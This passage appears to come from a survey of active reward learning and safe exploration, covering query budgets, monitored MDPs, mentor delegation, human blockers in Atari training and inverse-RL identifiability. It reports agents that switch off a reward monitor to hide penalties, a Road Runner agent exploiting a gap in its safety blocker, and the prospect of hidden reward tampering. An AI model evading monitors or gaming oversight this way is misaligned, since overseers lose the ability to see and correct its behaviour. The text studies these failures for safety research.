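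The robot thinks the mud penalty m is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so it expects 9 − 2 = 7 from the muddy route and 7.29 from the dry one, and it takes the dry route. If it knew m, it would take the muddy route and earn 8 when m is 1, and take the dry route and earn 7.29 when m is 3, for an average of 7.645. The value of information is therefore 7.645 − 7.29 = 0.355 per episode. With 100 episodes left, c = 5 and k = 1, the limit is about seven queries.

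This limit is generous because, with k = 1, the agent may spend as much on labels as the knowledge is worth, which leaves no profit. The formula also ignores noise. One label is enough if someone reports the damage exactly, but the agent might need far more than seven if the reports are very noisy.

The rule's main strength is that it sets a limit of zero for states the agent can't avoid. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with the "long-Y" environment, a corridor that ends in a fork. As in Schulze and Evans's Late Fork, only labels at the fork are worth requesting. An agent that requests 25 labels for each state-action pair, as one of their baselines did, wastes 25 labels on every step of the corridor.

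They tested their methods over 4,096 episodes with query costs of 1 and 10. In the long-Y environment, the rules based on the value of information did best. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end, those rules earned higher returns than the other methods before query costs, but they requested so many labels that they did worse after those costs were subtracted. A method that simulated the whole task to choose a single query limit for all states did better there. Results in a small grid were similar.

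At the high query cost, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues think this was because the task was hard and the agent's prior was optimistic. Another possible reason is that the labels cost more than the agent could earn. With two actions in each of the ten states, 25 labels for each state-action pair make 500 labels, which cost 5,000 in total. If reaching the end gives a reward of 1, 4,096 perfect episodes earn only 4,096. The paper presents these experiments as preliminary, but any test of active learning in this setting should include an agent that never queries.

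### Planning to learn

Schulze and Evans replaced the rules of thumb with planning. They treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state, so a query becomes an action that changes them. Their program then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures to estimate the value of each choice. In principle, with enough simulations, it finds the best plan given the agent's beliefs.

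An existing version of this search almost never queried. A simulated query looks worthwhile only if the simulated agent then uses the answer, but the simulated agent acted on what the real agent had learned, so simulated queries seldom looked worthwhile until the real agent had queried. Schulze and Evans let the simulated agent learn during the simulation as well. They tested this version on two arms that gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, with c = 0.5. In tasks of more than 15 rounds, it earned nearly as much as an agent that knew the better arm from the start and paid for three labels. In shorter tasks it sometimes missed a worthwhile query, because an early query is worthwhile only if the agent makes no mistakes afterwards, and most simulated futures contain mistakes.

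They also compared it with two versions of Q-learning, one that used the mind-changing heuristic and one that queried each action the first N times the agent took it. The table shows average returns after subtracting query costs.

| Task | Tree search | Mind-changing heuristic | First N times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork (N = 4), 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
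| Early Fork (N = 5), 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork (N = 5), 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

Planning was best on the random tasks and the short forks, but in the longest task it did much worse than even the crudest rule. The agent there had to plan over 250 steps with the same number of simulations as in the short tasks. A longer task also gives an agent more time to benefit from labels it requested indiscriminately. The crude rule was also helped by all the rewards being similarly noisy, so a single value of N suited every action.

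### When a label is not simply for sale

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can always see a reward if it pays. But a household robot may be unable to see its reward because its owner has gone out or the kitchen sensor is broken. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes such tasks by adding a monitor, a second process that determines which rewards the agent sees. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is at home, and its own rewards, such as a penalty for keeping a camera on. The agent tries to maximise the sum of both kinds of reward, including those it doesn't see. Paying c for a label is the special case in which the monitor always shows the reward when the agent requests it.

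An agent that can turn off its reward monitor has to decide how to count the rewards it doesn't see, and the obvious choices go wrong. Suppose that moving from square B to square A gives a reward of −10 and moving back gives 2. An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero can turn the monitor off on the way to A and on again for the way back. It then records a total reward of 2 per round trip, when the true total is −8.

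Parisi and colleagues found the same behaviour in a grid of nine squares, where reaching the goal added 1 to the reward, each penalty square subtracted 10, and monitoring subtracted 0.2 per step. The agent that counted unseen rewards as zero walked through the penalty squares unmonitored. A second agent, which learned only from steps with a visible reward, kept monitoring all the way to the goal. In a version where the agent had to press a button to turn the monitor on, this second agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

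The method that worked in every version kept a running average of the rewards seen for each action in each square and used it whenever the reward was hidden. Because the monitor doesn't change the reward itself, an average from monitored steps also applies to unmonitored ones. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method leads to the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every state and can see every reward at least sometimes, and if the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. With noisy rewards, learning took up to twice as long as for an agent that saw every reward.

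Random exploration is inefficient when the agent has to do something specific before it can see any rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must press a button that carries a penalty to learn the best policy, although the best policy never presses it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that devotes some episodes to finding rewards the agent has never seen and the rest to earning as much reward as possible. It outperformed the earlier method in 43 of 48 test tasks and matched it in the other five. Knowing in advance how the monitor worked reduced the number of steps the agent needed by 30% in the task that tested this.

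Kazemipour and colleagues also give the first guarantee on learning time for these problems, a limit on the number of steps the agent takes with a poor policy. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest chance of seeing a reward, excluding rewards the agent can never see. If a monitor shows the reward only one time in 20, learning may take 20 times as long as if it always did. They show for a simpler bandit problem that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

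Their method also covers rewards that the agent can never see. After enough failed attempts to observe them, it assumes they are as low as possible. This protects the agent against hidden penalties, but also makes it pass up large rewards that nobody can ever confirm. The method works only in small tasks because it counts visits to individual states. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) addresses large tasks, where an agent can't see the reward for every action in every state and has to infer some of them from similar cases.

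### Experience first, labels later

An agent can learn where its actions lead without any reward labels, so it may make sense to explore first and ask about rewards later, when it knows which ones matter. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies the extreme case, in which the agent explores without seeing any rewards and must then find a good policy for any reward function it is given.

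The algorithm assigns an artificial reward of 1 for reaching each state in turn and uses an ordinary learning method to find policies that get there. The agent then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records where each action leads. It uses these records to estimate the transition probabilities, and can then plan for any reward without further exploration. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they hardly affect the return of any policy.

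An agent that explores without seeing its reward needs more experience. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and an allowed error of ε, an agent that knows its reward function in advance needs on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that an agent without it needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² in the worst case, which is 100 times as many for a task with 100 states. After exploring, however, the agent needs at most one exact label for each action in each state, or 400 labels if there are four actions. This trade suits a simulator, where steps cost almost nothing, but not a robot that wears out with use or a task where some of the states to be explored involve irreversible harm. It can also help when designers keep revising the reward function, because the same records serve every revision. By these formulas, exploring once takes fewer episodes than learning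 from scratch for each revision if there are more than about S revisions.

Later work simplified the method and relaxed the problem. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) directly reduces the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward function, without a separate learning method for each state. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) also covers an agent that knows a set of possible reward functions before exploring and learns afterward which one is true. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) extends the problem to several agents that explore together.

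If the experience has already been collected, the only remaining choice is which parts of it to label. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice using records without rewards and a budget that covered only some of the states. It found three kinds of state worth labelling early: states on the best routes, states from which the agent can return to a good route after leaving it, and states with penalties.

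In a tree-shaped task, labelling the best choice of 10% of the states led to a return of 17.1, almost as high as the return of about 17.7 from labelling all of them. But finding that choice required trying many sets of labels. With the same budget, the best simple rule reached only 8.0 and random selection 5.7.

No simple rule worked in every task. In a task with a cliff, labelling a random 30% of the states led to an average return of −1,275, while favouring the states that the current policy visits led to −93. The learner counted unlabelled rewards as zero, so an unlabelled cliff probably looked harmless, as the penalty squares did to Parisi and colleagues' agent. In a task with two rooms and the same budget, random selection did best, with a return of 0.5 against 0.1 for all the other rules. The records contained few visits to the doorway between the rooms, so rules based on how often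 the agent visited a state tended to miss it.

Chaudhari and colleagues got close to the best choice of states with a method that adds one state at a time, choosing whichever most improves the resulting policy. Each addition requires measuring the true return of a new policy for every candidate state, so choosing 25 of 50 states takes on the order of 1,250 measurements. If a person has to score the runs to get these measurements, labeling all 50 states would be less work.

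## Dangerous exploration and asking for help

An agent that queries its reward learns how good an action was only after taking it. In the grid example, a robot that makes a wrong move loses some reward but can do better on the next run. Other mistakes leave the agent no chance to try again. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if entering it makes the agent lose a fixed share of all the reward it could have earned, whatever it does afterwards.

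Kosoy's example has two states. In one, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to the other state, a trap where it gets no reward from then on. In a second possible world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must still choose a first action, and however it chooses, it has at least a 50% chance of entering the trap in one of the two worlds. Over 1,000 steps, its expected regret in that world is about 500 or more, and this doubles if the task is twice as long. Requesting reward labels doesn't help, because the agent can get the label that would identify the trap only after entering it.

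Under standard guarantees in reinforcement learning, the average regret per step falls towards zero as the task gets longer, which is impossible here. Kosoy describes three ways researchers get around this. Some assume that there are no traps, some assume that the agent returns to the start after every episode, and some compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from wherever it has ended up. By the last measure, an agent in the trap counts as behaving perfectly, because all its actions are equally useless.

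Algorithms designed under these assumptions are dangerous when the assumptions are false. Many occasionally take a random action, so, as Kosoy points out, they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose one of an agent's two actions is fatal, and the agent picks at random on one step in 100 and takes the safe action otherwise. It has a 0.5% chance of taking the fatal action on each step, and a 0.7% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

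Much of what people know about danger is intuitive and hard to write down, so designers may find it easier to let the agent ask a person than to list the dangerous actions in advance.

### Handing over the risky moves

In Kosoy's method, the agent can either act itself or delegate the move to a mentor, who acts in its place while the agent watches. Each delegation is a query, and the label is the mentor's action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing where actions lead and how often the mentor would take them. It samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before sampling again. Before every move, it checks the policy's action against all the hypotheses that are still plausible. It takes the action if the mentor would sometimes take it under every one of them, and otherwise it delegates.

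The mentor must never enter a trap, and must take the best long-term action with at least a small probability ε. Otherwise the mentor can be mediocre. In a bandit where every action is safe, even a mentor who acts at random qualifies, and the agent eventually does much better than the mentor.

In the two-state example, the agent may suspect that a is the good action, but it delegates to the mentor because the mentor would never take a under the other hypothesis. The mentor takes a, which rules out the other hypothesis, so the agent needs only this one query.

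Queries become rarer in larger problems for the same reason. The agent delegates only when plausible hypotheses differ on what the mentor might do. A hypothesis is wrong if it ruled out an action the mentor takes, and it loses probability if it predicted an action the mentor keeps passing over. The agent discards hypotheses that become very unlikely, with a small risk of discarding the true one, and eventually the remaining hypotheses differ little in what they predict.

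Kosoy measures the length of a task by H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. A rate of 0.99 means that roughly the next 100 steps matter. The regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most as H^(1/4). If H is 100 million and we ignore constant factors, the agent loses at most 1% of the possible reward and asks at most about 100 questions. However, one of the ignored factors in the regret bound is N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, and the bound exceeds the total reward the agent could earn.

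### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A self-driving car never sees exactly the same scene twice, and nobody can give it a short list of hypotheses that is sure to include the true one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between situations instead.

In their model, the agent sees a situation at every step and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has a probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes μ. Its chance of getting through all T steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. The goal is for this product to approach the mentor's as T grows, which is much stricter than keeping the average risk low. With a 1% risk at each step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 0.004%.

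The agent can reuse an answer because of an assumption called local generalisation. If x is the current situation and x′ is one where it has already asked, then

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Copying the mentor's answer from a situation at a distance of 0.01 therefore adds at most 0.01 × L to the risk.

Similarity alone doesn't prevent catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides a line into short sections and chooses the right action for each section independently, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the next. Suppose a task has a million steps and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks in 1,000 of the sections. In the other 9,000 it has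 to guess, and it is wrong half the time. Each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor's behaviour must therefore follow a pattern that the agent can learn. The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and this class has a finite VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many arbitrary combinations of actions a class can fit. With a finite VC dimension, the situations must also be spread out somewhat at random. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. When it proposes an action, it looks for the nearest situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too far away, the agent asks and does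 what the mentor does.

Learning the mentor's policy limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The agent asks less often over time because each answer makes nearby situations familiar. On a line of length 1, with a threshold of 0.01, about 100 answers per action cover the whole line. In ten dimensions, the same threshold would require roughly 10²⁰ answers per action.

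This left open whether such an agent could also earn a high reward in a world with irreversible moves. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state but acts separately, so an agent that falls into a trap is still compared with a mentor who may have avoided it. If R bounds the total extra risk the agent takes by departing from the mentor's choices, then over T steps the agent earns at most about T × R less than the mentor. Because R shrinks as T grows, the average loss per step goes to zero. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never sees a reward, so it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can do better.

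The bounds on regret and on the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The table shows the resulting bound on queries, ignoring constants.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a query in a task of a million steps | Length of task at which the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million steps |
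| 5 | 32% | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² steps |

The bound on the extra chance of catastrophe shrinks just as slowly. A robot with a camera has far more than ten dimensions, so although the result establishes that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient, it isn't a practical way to build one. Plaut and colleagues also consider their algorithm unready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent recorded data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

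### Without anyone to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that a human supervisor for every AI system may become impractical as the number of systems grows. It gives the agent a fallback action known to be safe. In Kosoy's two-state world, a fallback that earned nothing would keep the agent out of the trap, but the agent would earn no more than it would in the trap. To do better, the agent needs evidence about dangerous actions from experiences that do no lasting damage. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a person who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning. Their model doesn't cover this kind of learning.

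*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues for abstention by language-model agents, which can delete records, send messages and make payments. If an agent acts on an unverified assumption at its second step, the later steps build on that assumption, and an irreversible early action can also rule out ways to correct the mistake.

### How long a person has to watch

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured how much human time it takes to prevent every catastrophe during training. They defined one outcome as catastrophic in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. A person could prevent all of these at the last moment, without any skill at the game.

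For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions, replacing each with a safe one and penalizing the agent. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders, and still played well. In Road Runner, supervision reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths in a million frames.

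Large penalties without blocking didn't stop the catastrophes in any of the games, in Pong seemingly because the network forgot what it had learned. An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes, and the rate fell to zero only when the researchers stopped its learning and removed the randomness from its choices. Such an agent would not learn to avoid a trap from a single visit.

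Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed to train the Blocker).

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. Catastrophes were frequent because the untrained agent kept attempting them. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one per 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from an agent like that to train the Blocker would take about 110 days of continuous watching. At $50 an hour, the cost would rise from about $220 to $133,000.

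Saunders and colleagues conclude that their implementation would not scale to harder games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. They estimate that watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

One suggested remedy is active learning, which could let the person take a break while the agent is far from danger. This could save a lot of the person's time, since 165 of every 166 observations in the Pong experiment contained nothing to block. But the program that decides when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

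Later methods for robots are designed to require less watching by a person. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they could not leave on their own, such as having pushed an object off the table, and to ask for help if they got stuck anyway. These robots needed fewer interventions than robots trained with earlier methods. This approach works when a person can undo the damage, for example by putting the object back.

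In most learning on real robots, the operator still decides when to step in, according to *UniIntervene* (2026). Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), gives this decision to a second learned agent, which also chooses the correction and then returns control. A person can still take over as a last resort, but only if someone is watching.

### Labelling imagined accidents

A person can also label dangerous behaviour that never happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called ReQueST. It first learns a world model, a program that predicts the result of each action. It then uses the model to generate behaviours, has a person label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains a reward model on the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training.

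To choose a query, ReQueST looks for the imagined behaviour τ with the highest value of J(τ) + λ log p(τ). Here p(τ) is the probability of the behaviour under the world model, and λ controls how realistic the query must be. J is one of four acquisition functions, which the method uses in turn:

- disagreement among several reward models, to find uncertain cases;
- high predicted reward, to find behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good;
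- low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- distance from behaviours the person has already labelled, to add variety.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated labellers. In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used labels only for behaviour from the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

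The comparison with random selection is more relevant to active learning. ReQueST learned navigation and handwritten-digit classification faster than a baseline that could also use the world model but picked behaviours at random, and it clearly outperformed that baseline in a car-racing game. The gains did not come from any single acquisition function. Removing the uncertainty queries reduced performance most in navigation, while removing the low-reward queries reduced it most in car racing, because the agent then saw few examples of leaving the road. In digit classification, the novelty queries helped at first but later slowed learning by returning to similar-looking digits.

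Reddy and colleagues wrote the world model for the navigation task by hand, which makes that result less impressive. In the racing game, the model learned from random driving, which on a real road would cause the accidents the method is supposed to prevent. When the test conditions were the same as in training, ReQueST did no better in navigation and digit classification than labelling examples from the training environment, and sometimes did worse. It kept its advantage in the racing game, where training and testing always started the same way.

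*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the test with human contractors. The agent had to collect up to three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each exploring the arena safely, which produced 15,000 recordings for the world model. Another contractor then watched clips generated by the world model and drew a curve for each, showing how good the situation was at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 showed behaviour with especially high or low predicted reward.

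An ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena, and all the remaining falls were mistakes contractors made while exploring. But its agent collected two apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

The contractors spent 160 hours exploring and only 10 hours labelling. At $50 an hour, exploration cost $8,000 and reward labels cost $500, so even perfect label selection could save only 6% of the total. Labels would make up a larger share of the total if the same world model were used for many tasks. Performance levelled off after about 250 of the 700 curves, and none of the baselines used random clips in place of the 200 selected ones, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels the selection saved.

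The type of label made a large difference. When contractors marked only good, neutral and unsafe moments, the agent barely managed to collect one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed it eating one. The curves also rewarded it for getting closer to an apple, so it could learn from many more clips.

Rahtz and colleagues note that the method works best when danger builds up gradually. A person can mark the area near a cliff as risky, but the danger arises almost instantly when a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe. For some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, few people could provide the safe exploration. The labeller must also be able to recognise the danger, and may not be able to if a future system tampers with its reward in ways people can't see.

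### Mentors who make mistakes

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly still has a 63% chance of causing one within 10,000 steps. They suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent for that task. In Kosoy's method, a mentor's mistake can also do lasting damage, because the agent treats a dangerous action as safe once it has seen the mentor take it.

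Small labelling errors can have large effects. Saunders and colleagues' first Blocker for Road Runner worked well until, after 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level and earn more points. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate to a twentieth of what it had been. Rechecking existing labels may therefore be a better use of a person's time than collecting new ones.

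An agent can also learn how far to trust its advisers. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) gives a language model a memory of how reliable each adviser has been. In the harder of two test settings, the model was right 63.4% of the time without advice. When all the advice was misleading, following the advisers' majority vote reduced this to 1.2%, while using the memory gave 65.0%. With the memory, the model's consultation rate also fell from 85% to 18% as the share of misleading advice rose from none to all. But the method doesn't protect an agent from a mentor whose first mistake is fatal, because the agent has to survive bad advice to learn from it.

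If a program rescues the agent, the agent can learn to stay where rescue usually works. *SafeExplorer* (2026) studied simulated robots with a recovery program that takes over when they leave a safe region. A four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery program survived 91.3% of these exits when the method took the success of past rescues into account, and 70.4% when it didn't. The two versions did equally well on robots with reliable recovery programs. These rates come from one training run for each combination of robot and method.

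Unnecessary help can also cause failure. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a language model critic interrupts an agent when the critic predicts a mistake. In some examples, the interruption led the agent to do more research and answer correctly. In another, the agent had already identified the actress from the sitcom *Roseanne* who was in *Scream 2*, but the critic made it search. The critic then interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

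### Dangers that look familiar

An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations has to recognise them. Plaut and colleagues assume in their theory that the agent can measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built. They give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer rose sharply above 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would treat the images as nearly identical and reuse the wrong answer without asking.

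World models have the same weakness, because they can be wrong about places nobody has explored. In one of Rahtz and colleagues' arenas, the agent had to avoid touching certain red blocks. If no block was visible at the start of an episode, the world model generated blocks in arbitrary places, so the researchers chose starting positions from which the agent could see the blocks. They also found that their models did not match the real environment closely enough, or stay coherent long enough, for them to test an agent's safety by simulating whole episodes in the models.

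*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tested a partial remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. A filter used a world model, trained on 3,000 safe and unsafe attempts, to identify dangerous actions and replace them. Without a measure of the model's uncertainty, the filter rated some unfamiliar actions as safer than they were and proposed unsafe ones. Treating high uncertainty as a danger reduced failures. The filter can still miss a danger if the model makes a wrong prediction with low uncertainty.

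## How many expert answers are enough in theory

A mentor's answers can keep an agent safe even if the agent never learns why the mentor gave them. In IRL, however, the learner tries to infer the reward behind the answers, and some uncertainty about that reward remains no matter how many answers the expert gives. In the grid example, a perfect expert who walks around the mud shows only that the penalty m is at least 1.71, however often the expert repeats the walk. Before counting labels, we therefore have to separate the uncertainty that queries can remove from the rest.

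### What no number of answers can settle

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. In a task that never ends, for example, doubling every reward or adding 5 to each leaves the best actions unchanged. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a learner can remove this ambiguity by rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1. Experimental ambiguity is between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the learner watched the expert but not in others, such as penalties of 2 and 200 for the mud.

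A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstrations by an expert who is assumed to be optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no learner can be sure of recognising when the true reward is zero everywhere, because someone with no preferences may happen to act as if they had some. They only require the learner to be right when the true reward is not constant. A program that accepts any reward consistent with the data may still return a useless constant reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) suggests choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random.

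Potential shaping creates a less obvious ambiguity. It assigns every state an arbitrary number Φ, its potential, and adds 0.9 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move, where 0.9 is the discount rate. If the dry square below the start has a potential of 5 and all other squares have 0, the robot earns an extra 4.5 for entering that square and loses 5 for leaving it one step later. Discounting reduces the loss to 4.5, so the two cancel. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on a 1999 proof that such changes never affect which policies are optimal, and works out the full set of changes with this property.

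*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this ambiguity is no longer harmless when the discount rate changes. Suppose m is 3 and the robot is later used with a discount rate of 0.5. Under the true reward, the muddy route returns 2 and the dry route 1.25, so the robot should go through the mud. Under the shaped reward, the bonus and the loss no longer cancel, which adds 2 to the dry route and makes it seem to return 3.25. The robot therefore takes the dry route and gets 0.75 less true reward than the mud would have given it, even though the reward it learned fit every demonstration perfectly.

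An expert who makes mistakes in a known way reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 enters the mud on 43% of walks if m is 2 and on 4% if m is 5, so the learner can estimate m from the frequency. The learner can also rule out a zero reward, because the expert would then act at random. But the method fails for large penalties. At m = 20 the expert enters the mud about once in 88 million walks, so the learner could not distinguish m = 20 from m = 200 with any realistic number of demonstrations.

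### Halving a list of candidate rewards

Once the learner has a finite list of candidate rewards that predict different behaviour, it can search the list much as it searches a corridor by halving. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present what is, to their knowledge, the first active IRL method with a proven limit on the number of queries. The learner knows where every action leads, and each query asks the expert for the best action in one state. Each candidate reward recommends one action in every state, and the method works as follows:

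1. Group the states so that no candidate changes its recommendation within a group.
2. In each group, add up the probabilities of the candidates that recommend each action. The action with the highest total leads. Compute W = 2 × (its total) − 1, which is 1 if all candidates agree and 0 if the leading action has half the probability.
3. Ask the expert about a state in the group with the lowest W.
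4. Multiply the probability of each candidate by γ̂ if it recommended the expert's action and by β̂ if it didn't, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Here γ̂ is the assumed chance that the expert picks the best action, and β̂ is the assumed chance of each other action.

Step 3 has one exception. Two groups are neighbours if only one candidate changes its recommendation between them. If two neighbours have different leading actions, and W is above the minimum in both, the learner picks one of them at random and asks there. The candidate that switches must hold enough probability to change the leading action, so an answer in either group tests it directly.

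Let |H| be the number of candidates, t the number of queries and δ the acceptable chance of ending up with the wrong candidate. Melo and Lopes prove that

P(wrong candidate after t queries) ≤ |H| × (1 − λ)^t,

so t = (1/λ) × ln(|H|/δ) queries are enough. The rate λ is the product of two factors. One is the smaller of 1/4 and (1 − c*)/2, where c* describes how well the available states can split the candidates. The other depends on the expert's true probabilities, γ* for the best action and β* for any other:

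g = γ*(γ̂ − β̂)/γ̂ − β*(γ̂ − β̂)/β̂, taken in the state where it is smallest.

Suppose there are two actions and 500 candidates, and the expert is right 90% of the time while the learner cautiously assumes 80%. Then g is 0.375. If c* is at most 0.5, λ is 0.094, and 99 queries are enough to find the right candidate with 95% probability. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about seven queries, and a million candidates need 180. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. Noise increases the number of queries much more than extra candidates do. If the expert is right 70% of the time and the learner assumes 60%, the 500 candidates need 443 queries.

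The bound works only if the learner overestimates the expert's error rate, because if it assumes exactly the right rate, g is zero and the bound is infinite. Melo and Lopes gave the learner the exact rate in their experiments, and it still needed only about ten queries to single out the right candidate from 500 in a driving task with 16,875 states, and about 20 in a maze with 900 states. The maze was probably harder because its reward was zero everywhere except at the goal, so many of the candidates led to similar behaviour. The proof therefore explains why the number of queries grows slowly, but it is a poor guide to how many are needed. The experiments compared the method with other active methods, not with random selection, so they don't measure how much active learning reduces the number of queries.

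The proof also requires that the true reward is on the list, that each candidate has a single best action in every state, and that a chain of neighbouring groups connects any two groups. If some candidate recommends the same action everywhere, c* is 1 and the bound again fails. This often happens in tasks with several equally good actions, such as crossing an open grid, where many routes have the same length. For such tasks, Melo and Lopes aim only to identify one good action in each state, rather than the whole reward.

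The learner could also ask for the reward in a state instead of the best action. The best action was usually more informative, because the learner can infer little about where the goal is from a reward of zero in an empty square, while the best move from that square points towards it.

The goal here is to identify the right candidate, even if another would lead to equally good behaviour. PAC-EIG, a Bayesian method from Bajgar and colleagues with its own guarantee, instead chooses queries that target the regret of the apprentice policy.

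### When the learner has no map

An expert's advice is hard to interpret if the learner doesn't know where actions lead. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of an expert who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may prefer the treasure but know that it is almost impossible to reach. To find out whether this explains the advice, the learner has to explore the paths as well as collect advice.

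Their method, AceIRL, doesn't commit to one reward. It keeps the whole set of rewards under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. This set has a simple description. Choose any value for each state, and any penalty of zero or more for each action the expert avoids. A reward fits if it equals the value of the current state, minus the expected value of the next state, minus the penalty. The learner can get this wrong in two ways, and Lindner and colleagues show that the error in the reward is at most the sum of both:

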